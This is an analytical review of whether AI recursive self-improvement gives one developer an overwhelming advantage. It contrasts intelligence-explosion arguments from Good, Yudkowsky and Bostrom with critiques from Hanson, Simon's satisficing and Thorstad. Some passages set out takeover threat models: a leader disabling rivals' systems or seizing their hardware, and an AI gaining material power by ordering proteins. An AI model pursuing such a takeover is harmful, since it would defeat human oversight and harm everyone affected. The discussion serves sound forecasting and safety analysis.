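# Does recursive self-improvement lead to an overwhelming advantage? Limited time, competition and good-enough decisions

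## Recursive self-improvement, optimising and satisficing: what is in dispute

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at that work. Some researchers expect it to give whoever starts it first an overwhelming advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals together. Others doubt this, drawing much of their case from economics, psychology and biology. They argue that competitors never have unlimited time to think or to improve themselves, and that a decision slightly better than a good one seldom brings much more benefit. They add that animals still rely on rules of thumb after billions of years of evolution under fierce competition.

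The expectation goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good largely welcomed this prospect. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he added the condition that it be docile enough to let people keep control of it.

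Good's argument needs further premises to show that recursive self-improvement leads to an overwhelming advantage. Each machine could improve on the last by a smaller margin. If successive machines have abilities of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each is better than the one before, but none reaches 2. The argument also does not establish how long each step takes, and it compares machines with people, not the owner of one machine with the owners of others.

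### Assistance, autonomy and explosion

AI companies do not agree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some apply the term whenever AI helps improve models, and others only when AI does the work fully autonomously. The broad definition at the top of this section covers both, so it helps to distinguish between AI that speeds up human researchers, AI that builds its successor alone, and explosive growth.

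AI already speeds up human researchers. METR, an independent research organisation, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how the AI company Anthropic develops its models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had made progress in one year that would previously have taken about two, with people in control and the models working mostly as research assistants. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is in such a process. At this stage the best answer seems to be a whole company, including its staff, chips and models.

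An AI system that builds its successor alone is a different case. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a closed loop as a system generating, validating and applying its own improvements without human review. They sorted 1,250 recent papers and found that nearly all fall short of this. In the typical study, a system improves against a fixed outside test, and people audit the results. In principle, a system could go further and rewrite the test used to judge its improvement, which Chen and colleagues call the open-ended case. Anthropic does not seem to have closed the loop either. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish understood METR to have concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

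An intelligence explosion is self-improvement in which capability grows ever faster and far exceeds the human level. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described it as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which progress that would take many years at the current rate happens in months. Full autonomy does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. If each AI system designs its successor with no human help, but every new generation takes six months to train and adds only as much ability as the last one did, progress continues at a constant pace.

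### Choosing a flat while other people are viewing it

The rest of the vocabulary comes from the study of human decisions. Ana is looking for a flat in a city where twelve are available. She can view two a day, and each flat has a one-in-five chance every day of going to somebody else.

Ana could optimise, that is, search for the best available option by a stated measure. She would combine rent, distance and daylight into a score, view all twelve flats over six days, and go back for the one that scored highest. If she saw that flat on the first day, other people have had five days to take it, and the chance that it is still free is 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

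Or she could satisfice, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard. Say she wants a rent under 1,100 euros, a commute of at most half an hour, and a bedroom that does not face the street. This standard is her aspiration level. She may well sign on the second day for a flat that would have come fourth or fifth on the full list. She could end the week without a flat if she sets the level too high, or live for years in a poor one if she sets it too low.

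A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information, such as "Never view a flat on a main road". Satisficing is also a heuristic, because it lets Ana ignore every flat she has not yet seen.

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) uses a similar case from the seller's side. A house owner may receive offers one at a time and have to accept or refuse each before the next arrives. An owner with an offer of 16,000 dollars does not know what will come next, so knowing that 25,000 would be better is little help to him.

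None of this shows that satisficing is better in general. Ana satisfices because viewing flats takes time and someone else may take a good one while she keeps looking. If she had an assistant who could inspect all twelve flats in an hour, she could get the best one. Those who expect an overwhelming advantage think of advanced AI as that assistant. Their opponents ask what happens if every other flat-hunter has one too, or if the delay comes from waiting for the landlord to be available rather than from the inspections.

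### Four claims between the loop and the advantage

To get from recursive self-improvement to an overwhelming advantage, one has to hold all of the following:

1. Improvements feed further improvements. An AI system that is better at AI research makes the next gain come sooner, or makes it larger.
2. Greater ability yields better decisions, and does so in trade, strategy or war as well as on tests with known answers.
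3. Better decisions win contests. The side that chooses better beats the side that chooses adequately, and does so reliably enough for the difference to count.
4. The winner has time to collect. Its gains arrive before rivals act first, catch up or join forces.

People who argue from limited time and good-enough decisions can accept that improvements lead to further improvements, but they dispute that this produces an overwhelming advantage. They hold that extra ability soon stops improving decisions by much, that contests often go to whoever makes an acceptable move in time or gets lucky, and that rivals rarely hold off long enough for a leader to exploit its lead. They also apply the point about time to self-improvement itself, since training and testing a new system takes months, during which rivals are training theirs. Some critics go further and doubt that self-improvement will sustain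 itself, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

A chain of four claims like this is weaker than it seems. Someone who thinks each claim is 80% likely if the earlier ones are true should give the conclusion a probability of only about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

But this way of counting treats each claim as simply true or false, although the outcome depends on how strongly each one holds. A huge gain in ability can make up for poor returns on ability. Suppose that every tenfold gain in ability adds the same amount to a competitor's prospects, which is a severe case of shrinking returns. A competitor with twice its rivals' ability then gains about 0.30 of that amount (the base-10 logarithm of 2), while one with a million times their ability gains six times that amount. Critics therefore have to show that the gap in ability stays modest as well as that returns shrink. The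 size of the gap depends on how strongly the loop compounds and how closely rivals follow.

In a contest where the first to finish takes everything, such as a patent race, a one-week lead can be enough to win, and no intelligence explosion is needed. But it is doubtful whether any single contest of this sort has a prize big enough to decide the outcome of all the others.

### Rate, lead and overwhelming advantage

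METR's finding about Anthropic concerns a rate of progress, not Anthropic's lead over other companies.

Suppose laboratory A scores 100 points on some scale of capability, laboratory B scores 90, and each gains 10 points a year. B's lag, the time it needs to reach A's present capability, is twelve months. If AI assistance doubles both laboratories' pace to 20 points a year, A stays 10 points ahead, but B's lag falls to six months.

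If only A speeds up, however, A stands at 120 a year later and B at 100, which leaves B two years behind at its old pace. A faster rate therefore produces a larger lead only as long as competitors don't obtain whatever caused it. Anthropic seems to share this view. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The leader can also change without anyone speeding up. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has argued that one company halting alone would change who leads and achieve nothing broader.

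If A keeps its two-year lead, it sells better products and finds the flaws in other people's software sooner. But the other laboratories together may own more chips than A, and they can pool what they know. Governments control the armies and the courts. A system two years out of date may be good enough to defend a network, or to copy an idea once A has shown that it works. A could then beat any one rival at almost anything and still be unable to prevail over all of them together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the ability to prevail over all rivals together a "decisive strategic advantage". A two-year lead gives A that advantage only if A can use the time to do something the others can neither stop nor undo.

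Even an intelligence explosion need not give one laboratory an overwhelming advantage if several go through it at nearly the same time. But when capability grows explosively, a lag of a few weeks can mean an enormous gap in ability. Two people may therefore agree on how many weeks separate the leader from the next laboratory and still disagree about who would win.

### How the question arose

The two halves of the dispute developed separately. Simon developed his account of satisficing in the 1950s as a criticism of the economists' picture of a person who calculates everything, and his work on how organisations decide won him the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics, according to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*. Good published his argument about machines in 1965. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length whether a single AI project could suddenly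 surpass the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected an abrupt, local jump, while Hanson expected improvements to accumulate gradually across many projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014, and Brundage (2015), in a review, found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Nobody had a working loop to measure until 2026. Chen and colleagues counted a handful of papers on self-improving AI per quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic published figures on its own loop in June and September of that year, and METR published its outside assessment in November.

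## The case that self-improvement leads to an overwhelming advantage

Good thought an intelligence explosion would follow "unquestionably" once a machine could design better machines. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment. A company that invests its profits in new machinery may get back more or less than it spent. Similarly, an AI system can use its abilities to find better algorithms or obtain more computing power, and the improved system can do the same again. Yudkowsky calls the resulting gains in ability the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He expects an overwhelming advantage because he thinks these returns are large and arrive quickly.

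### The nuclear pile

His illustration is the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started up at the University of Chicago in December 1942. A neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of those split more atoms. k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time, and each time the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After a final pull of twelve inches, k was 1.0006 and the count kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

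Suppose each improvement to an AI system leads to k further improvements of the same size. One improvement by a human engineer then yields 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−k) as long as k is below 1. At k = 0.5 the total is 2, so self-improvement doubles the value of the engineer's work. At k = 0.9 the total is 10, and at k = 0.99 it is 100. At k = 1 or above the sum has no limit. A system could therefore look unimpressive for years while k rose slowly, then gain far more from each improvement once k rose slightly further.

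The sum leaves out time. About 0.6% of the pile's neutrons came out late, from the slow decay of the fragments of split atoms. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did. In self-improvement, the counterpart of this delay is the generation time, which is how long one full turn of the improvement loop takes.

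Yudkowsky expects short generation times, because an AI system can rewrite software or rent existing computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He would prefer an investment that returns 1.001 times the stake every hour to one that returns a hundred times the stake in a year. Over a year, the hourly investment compounds to more than 6,000 times the stake.

He rightly denies that he is arguing by analogy, since the behavior of uranium is not evidence about software. The calculation also assumes that k is constant, but k may start above 1 and fall below it if each improvement is harder to find than the last. He tentatively attributes to Hanson the view that k is only slightly above 1 and describes the whole economy. On that view, AI speeds up growth everywhere, and no single system gets far ahead of the others.

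In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson raised the case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned in 1962 to build software tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public a computer mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson thought the project failed because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought it failed because so little of the team's output fed back into its own ability, since tools like the mouse didn't improve the programmers' brains.

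### Small changes to an ape brain

Why expect k to be above 1 for an AI system that *can* change its own "brain"? Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and have much the same overall anatomy. Yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees depend on humans to leave them some forest. He argues as follows:

1. Evolution did not need ever longer periods for each gain in intelligence. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* about 1.8 million.
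2. Extra thinking kept paying for itself. The brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If more intelligence had stopped being useful, more efficient brains would have shrunk and saved food. They grew instead.
3. Natural selection achieved all this without foresight, and without using its own products. No *Homo erectus* ever worked on the design of *Homo sapiens*. An AI system that is good at AI research would apply each gain to finding the next, so a steady climb would become an accelerating one.

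Yudkowsky admits that the first step is hard to quantify. Nobody has a scale for comparing the mental gain in those two periods, and competition among early humans may have depended increasingly on intelligence.

The more damaging reply, from Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), is that culture made humans powerful. Humans had language precise enough to pass on what they learned, free hands to use it, and wide ranges over which to spread it. Hanson also argues that culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, and that chimpanzees have some but too little. A modest change that took our ancestors past this threshold could then have made them vastly more powerful without any great change in how brains work.

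Later writers have developed this reply. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that chimpanzees have fairly good memory, abstraction and social skills but are seriously lacking in language, imitation and teaching. According to *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly for a long time with little effect, until culture let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. On this account, AI research has no comparable untapped potential for someone to release.

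Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed thresholds, but he doubts that so young a species is already 99% of the way past them. People still pass on knowledge by talking, and they take twenty years to train a physicist. If they could copy complete skills from one head to another, or duplicate Einstein a thousand times, they might gain as much again. But he also says this argument could fail if going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little multiplies a civilisation's achievements by more than every later improvement in communication.

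Hanson seems to have the better explanation of the human case. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, yet they did not get to the Moon, which weakens the evidence that gains in intelligence compound. The human case is less reassuring about whether rivals could keep up, because whatever put humans ahead, their nearest relatives never acquired it. Hanson himself says that chimpanzees could not copy humans well enough to profit from human culture, whereas latecomers to farming and industry still made large gains.

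### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom expresses the argument as an equation, dI/dt = O/R. The rate at which a system's intelligence (I) grows equals the effort put into improving it, which he calls optimisation power (O), divided by the system's resistance to improvement, or recalcitrance (R).

Bostrom expects optimisation power, the effort put into improving AI, to rise once AI reaches human level. At first it would rise because success attracts money and researchers. After a later crossover point, much of the effort would come from the AI itself and grow as the AI improves. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter, adds that he thinks recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, is likely to fall. The rise in optimisation power could on its own take AI from human level to far beyond it at a fast or medium pace.

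Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence, because a system makes the easy improvements first and then has to search longer for the rest. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and supplies all its own optimisation power, which always equals its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 (e¹⁰) after ten units of time. If recalcitrance also equals intelligence, it cancels out the optimisation power, so the system gains 1 per unit of time and reaches 11 over the same period.

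Benthall then argues that one essential ability, prediction, is hard for a system to improve by itself. He considers an ideal statistical reasoner, which starts with prior beliefs and revises them as data come in. It can calculate more accurately only until its calculations are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to correct its prior beliefs except by learning from data, and to get more data it must interact with the outside world, which may be slow or expensive. A system that only rewrites its own software must therefore reach a point where its predictions stop improving.

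Benthall calls this "not a decisive argument", and he is right, because he does not estimate how far present systems are from that stopping point. If a system uses a thousandth of what its data and hardware allow, it can improve a great deal before his limits matter, and it may be able to buy more of both. Benthall also complains that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. Without units, the equation cannot show that an explosion will happen, but it does clarify the disagreement between the two sides, which is about how fast R rises compared with O.

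Growth can continue even when returns diminish. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives the example of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, where every term is smaller than the last but the sum still grows without limit. The sum grows slowly, however, and takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. A system that improved in this way could keep improving without limit, but it would not have a great lead over others unless it took its steps extremely fast.

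### Conditions for a decisive strategic advantage

A system could have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage while still being far from the limits of what is possible. According to a chapter summary by the blog Productivity Readers (2020), he thinks a machine that reaches strong superintelligence months before any other may have enough time to deal with its potential challengers.

Months suffice only if several things are true at once. Yudkowsky's description of a "local" takeoff, in which one project leaves the rest behind, and Hanson's list of what lets one competitor dominate an industry overlap a good deal. Together they suggest these conditions:

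- The leader's growth is fast compared with the lag of its nearest rival. Yudkowsky imagines a rival only seven days behind, at a moment when seven days of growth make the difference between merely good technology and technology that nobody else can resist.
- Progress depends on a few large insights. If it depends on thousands of small ones, no project is likely to have most of them.
- Rivals cannot obtain the leader's improvements. The leading projects keep their methods secret, or their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another.
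- The system can add hardware and still act as one agent. If it splits into parts with goals of their own, it becomes a population of competitors.
- Intelligence turns into material power soon enough. A system that thinks brilliantly inside a data centre still needs something to act with.

Yudkowsky believes that large enough returns on self-improvement would give one project an overwhelming advantage regardless of other conditions. If some trick led to superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology five seconds after its discovery, no rival would find the same trick in time. He concedes that this example is too extreme even for him. If growth took a year, secrecy and the number of competing projects would matter a great deal.

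He suggested that an AI that could predict how proteins fold would gain material power by ordering custom-made proteins from online laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours, and using them to build molecular factories. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins, but no molecular factories followed. This does not refute him, because AlphaFold was not designed to build them, but it suggests that going from solving a scientific problem to commanding an industry is harder than he thought.

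In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improved gradually, without such a sudden jump. He called this an argument by analogy and, after criticism, promised a significantly improved version.

### What machines have that animals and firms lack

Animals and firms have competed for a very long time without any of them taking over everything. People who expect an overwhelming advantage reply that neither can improve itself as software can. Yampolskiy lists the differences, of which these matter most:

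| | An animal | A firm | An AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second | Its staff think no faster than other people | It runs billions of steps a second, one after another |
| Copying | Its offspring inherit genes and have to learn skills afresh | It has to train every new employee | It can duplicate its best version, skills included |
| Shared learning | It imitates others, if it can | Its staff talk and write documents | Its copies could pass on what they learn directly |
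| Editable design | Its lineage changes by mutation, over generations | It can change its tools and structure, but not its employees' brains | It can rewrite its code or train a successor |

Yudkowsky illustrates the weakness of human groups with a chess game from 1999. Garry Kasparov played against a "World Team" on the internet, with about five thousand people voting on a typical move, and won after four months. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but it could not copy its best player's skill to the other members. Yudkowsky grants that the evidence is substantially weaker because Kasparov read the team's online discussions during the game.

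Faster thinking helps less when something else limits progress. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for their turn at the telescope. Yudkowsky replies that most laboratories close at night, which they would hardly do if their instruments were the main constraint. But he allows that slow work in the physical world could act like the pile's late neutrons and prevent a very fast explosion.

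These advantages are also why believers think animals are a poor guide. A lizard with a quick rule for catching flies competes mainly with other lizards, whose neurons are as slow as its own. Its descendants improve on the rule only when a useful mutation occurs. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading, and if it does, it takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. A software engineer can install a 3% improvement on every machine in an afternoon. The rules that animals use may therefore reflect how far a slow, blind search has got, and be weak evidence of the best that a mind could do.

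Citing evolution as proof that intelligence is useful, but dismissing it when it produces simple rules, may look selective. The defence is that evolution's successes are stronger evidence than its failures, because engineers should find it easier to build whatever a process without foresight managed to build, and need not fail where it did. This is plausible as an argument about how hard it is to build a mind, but much less so about how useful a better mind would be. For example, if a simple rule succeeds because the next gust of wind is unpredictable, faster hardware will not make the wind predictable.

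The table has a more basic problem. As Hanson points out, all four advantages belong to AI systems in general, so every competing AI team has them. They are good reasons to expect AI to outdo animals and ordinary firms, but they do not explain why one AI project would outdo the others, unless that project gets the benefit first and to a much greater degree.

### A high enough limit

Self-improvement could lead to an overwhelming advantage even if it eventually levels off. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth that looks explosive for a while and then flattens at some limit, possibly many orders of magnitude above its starting point. Computation has physical limits, but Yampolskiy thinks they may be too far away to matter in practice. Yudkowsky sees no reason why improvement should become sharply harder just above the human level, given that people play chess with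 visual systems that evolved for spotting tigers. Even a k below 1 might be enough, since at k = 0.99 the engineer's single improvement still becomes a hundred in total.

At a minimum, the argument requires self-improvement to stop far above the level rivals have reached by then. But rivals can keep improving after the leader stops, so the advantage also depends on how long they take to catch up. Suppose the limit is 1,000 times today's ability for everyone, and a rival starts improving itself three months after the leader. If ability doubles every month, the leader reaches the limit in ten months and is never more than eight times as able as the rival. If it doubles every week, the leader reaches the limit in ten weeks and is 1,000 times as able as the rival for about the last three weeks before the rival starts.

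In both cases the rival reaches the same limit three months after the leader, unless the leader uses its head start to prevent this, for example by shutting down its competitors' systems or taking control of the hardware they need.

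## The case from limited time and good-enough decisions

A head start of three months helps the leader only if it can do something decisive before its rivals respond. People who doubt that self-improvement leads to an overwhelming advantage think this is harder than it sounds, for reasons that apply to any competitor, whether human, animal or machine. Put as strongly as possible, their argument is:

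1. Competitors have to act before they have found the best option, because opportunities disappear and rivals take them.
2. Past some point, more thinking improves a decision very little.
3. Evolution is the oldest competition there is, and good-enough rules are common among animals. If searching for the best option reliably won, the animals that did so should have displaced the rest.
4. Improving oneself is also a way of spending time before acting, and its returns shrink too.
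5. So an agent that keeps optimising itself gains less over its rivals than its advocates expect.

The argument needs both premise 1 and premise 2. With unlimited time, a competitor might as well collect even the tiniest improvements. If every extra hour of thought helped as much as the last, it would often be worth missing an opportunity in order to think longer. Premise 3 is evidence that the first two hold in real contests, but it is only as strong as the comparison between animals and AI.

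The argument fails without premise 4, because someone who expects an overwhelming advantage could then answer that a self-improving AI thinks fast enough to find the best option in the time its rivals need to find a passable one.

### Choosing by aspiration level

This way of thinking goes back to Herbert Simon. Economists in the 1950s usually pictured a chooser who evaluates every alternative before picking one. Simon wanted the definition of rational behaviour to include the chooser's own limits, and his 1955 paper describes a simpler procedure. The chooser considers only some of the alternatives, one at a time, and sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of giving each a score. This is satisficing, as in Ana's search for a flat.

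The aspiration level rises after success and falls after failure. A chooser that keeps failing can also look for alternatives it had not considered. According to *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), Simon thought the more persistent an organism is, the more it relies on widening its search rather than lowering its standard.

The difference matters when rivals compete. A company that is losing customers to a rival with a better product will probably lose more if it lowers its standard, so it has to look for designs it has not yet considered. In Simon's sense of satisficing, the standard for a good-enough decision can therefore rise over time, and rivals who satisfice can still push one another towards better decisions.

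Callebaut reports in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (2007) that defenders of optimisation dismiss all this as "just a minor tweak" on the theory of optimal search, since a chooser can take the time and effort of thinking into account like any other drawback.

### A meal before the energy runs out

Simon's sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), turns from the decision-maker to its surroundings. It describes an animal looking for food along branching paths, with d paths leading onwards from every junction. A randomly scattered fraction p of the junctions have a heap of food big enough for one meal. The animal can see v moves ahead and can make H moves between meals before it starves. It explores at random until it sees food, walks straight there, eats, and rests until it needs to search again.

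Each move brings dᵛ new junctions into view, and the chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) to the power dᵛ. The animal needs v moves to reach food at the edge of its view, which leaves H − v moves for searching. Its chance of starving before the next meal, Q, is therefore:

Q = (1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ)

Simon supposes that one junction in 10,000 has food, that ten paths lead on from each, that the animal sees three moves ahead, and that it has 100 moves for searching. It then sees 1,000 new junctions with every move. Simon puts its chance of starving at about one in 10,000, though the formula gives about one in 22,000. An animal that noticed food only on stepping onto it would find a meal within 100 moves about 1% of the time, so a modest ability to look ahead makes survival almost certain when it would otherwise be very unlikely.

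Simon also calculates that with a third more moves for searching, the animal would starve less than once in 100,000 meals. If it could see four moves ahead instead of three, its chance of starving would fall below one in 10⁴⁰.

The last two improvements illustrate premise 2. The second hardly helps, even though it looks enormous, because an animal that sees three moves ahead already has only about a 4% chance of starving over 1,000 meals. The first, from two moves to three, matters far more, because an animal with the same energy store that sees only two moves ahead starves before its next meal about 36% of the time.

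Economists usually describe a rational chooser with a utility function, which scores every possible outcome by how much the chooser prefers it. Simon's animal survives without one, because it only needs to know whether it is hungry and whether it can see food. Every heap is a full meal, so it gains nothing by ranking them, and a meal on the fiftieth move keeps it alive as well as a meal on the second. It does not need to estimate probabilities either, although Simon uses them to calculate its chances. If it also needs water, it can look for both and give priority to whichever it will run out of first. Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimise.

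His later short story "The Apple", reproduced in Club Troppo's *a short story by herbert simon* (2020), describes what happens when such a creature acquires preferences. A man called Hugo lives alone in a castle of countless rooms, a few of which have a meal on the table. He spends about three hours a day looking for one. Then he starts to prefer white bread and ripe olives, and soon spends almost all his waking hours searching. He keeps records and comes to believe that green rooms tend to lead to white bread. This helps for a while, but his standards keep rising. He begins to score his meals, and the daily scores fall while he loses weight. Although his predictions improve, he ends up worse off than when he ate whatever he found.

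The model shows that an animal can survive without optimising, but not that optimising would bring no benefit. Natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, not just on whether it survives, and an animal that finds its meals in half the time can spend the time it saves raising young.

There are also no rivals in the model or in Hugo's castle. Suppose sharper-eyed animals move in and eat nine-tenths of the food, so that only one junction in 100,000 still has any. An animal that sees three moves ahead now starves before its next meal about 37% of the time. For one that sees four moves ahead, the chance is still only about one in 20,000. The extra move of foresight was nearly useless when food was plentiful, but now it greatly improves the animal's chance of survival.

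*Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2018) describes simulations with a similar pattern. The simulated foragers left each patch at close to the optimal time when food was scarce, but strayed further from it when food was plentiful. The modellers built this tendency into the foragers' preferences, so the simulations illustrate the idea but don't test it.

What counts as good enough therefore depends on the environment, which in a contest includes the other competitors. This fits Simon's theory of bounded rationality, which describes choice by agents with limited time, information and computing power. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in that theory. Simon compared an agent's computing abilities and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, which cut only together. Anyone who argues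 that today's good-enough decisions will remain good enough must show that stronger rivals will not change the environment.

### Where improvements come from

The animal in Simon's model cannot improve its own eyesight. Premise 4 is that an agent that *can* improve itself will do so slowly and with diminishing returns. Several critics of the intelligence explosion have argued for something similar.

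In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that develops tools that help it develop better tools. It keeps them to itself and waits until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve one another in cycles, but he thinks these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

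Hanson's explanation is the one he gave for Engelbart's failure, that useful tools need thousands of small insights from many people. A project that keeps to itself, as UberTool does, loses access to most of those insights. Hanson adds that the transitions to farming and industry left competitors much less unequal than some earlier transitions did. He attributes this mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people came to share more standards.

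One of those earlier transitions fits Hanson's argument poorly, because he says himself that our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list of what makes competitors unequal, but added others, including how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He expects one competitor to pull away from the rest where that happens quickly.

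A better reply is that one AI project could itself become a large community of builders and users. If ten thousand copies of a system use a tool all day and repair the faults they find, thousands of small insights may accumulate inside a single company. This would weaken Hanson's argument considerably but not completely, because the copies are likely to share the same blind spots, and they will not discover what goes wrong with a tool in a hospital or on a farm unless somebody uses it there.

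François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a related argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He says that intelligence is always ability in a particular situation, which includes a body, senses, tools, a language and other people. A much better brain in unchanged surroundings would achieve little more, and Chollet points out that most people with exceptionally high IQs do nothing exceptional. He thinks that no single brain could design a greater intelligence, that civilisation does the designing, and that it has been improving its own tools for centuries without causing an intelligence explosion.

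Chollet argues persuasively that surroundings matter, but the people with high IQs he uses as an example have brains much like everyone else's. A chimpanzee raised in a university town learns no physics, so a large enough difference between brains must matter a lot. An AI system's surroundings can also change. It learns from much of what civilisation has written down, and its owners can connect it to laboratories, customers and other machines. Making those connections takes time and money, which supports the claim that self-improvement takes time, but not that it leads nowhere.

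### How far improvements go

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. He illustrated diminishing returns with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never reaches 2 because each gain is half the previous one.

The limit depends heavily on how quickly the improvements shrink. If the first improvement adds 50% and each later one is 90% as large as the one before, the system ends up at 6 times its starting level. If each is 99% as large, it ends up at 51 times. Walsh says that most AI systems so far have made easy gains and then struggled, but he does not estimate how quickly the gains shrink.

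He also points to problems that grow too large for any computer. If a game allows 32 moves at each turn, a program that checks every line of play needs about 1,000 times the computing power to look two turns further (32 × 32 = 1,024). So even if computing power grows exponentially, the number of turns the program can look ahead grows only linearly.

But strong chess programs use heuristics to ignore nearly every line of play, and they still beat every human player. Walsh grants that heuristics often cope with problems that are hopeless in the worst case, and replies that heuristics have limits too. This is true, but it also reveals a weakness in premise 3. Even if good-enough rules are everywhere, they need not all be about equally good. One player can have an overwhelming advantage over another even if neither ever finds the provably best move.

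In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic case against explosive growth. He argues that the claim that growth will accelerate over many orders of magnitude is extraordinary, so a few suggestive considerations cannot support it. He recalls a famous 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. Population growth had been accelerating, but it slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

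One of Thorstad's more specific reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds that machines would face the same difficulty as people, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

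But chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers and money. In a self-improvement loop, better AI systems are additional researchers. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, and we can't tell that just from evidence that research has become harder for humans.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. Suppose a piece of research takes ten months, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous but cannot shorten the tenth, perhaps because somebody has to build a factory. The work can then go at most ten times as fast, however much the AI improves. He makes a similar point about physical constraints, such as the heat in a circuit or the size of an atom, which do rule out growth without limit. But a bottleneck can prevent an explosion and still allow a formidable lead. A laboratory that worked ten times as fast as its rivals for a year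 would make ten years of progress while they made one.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

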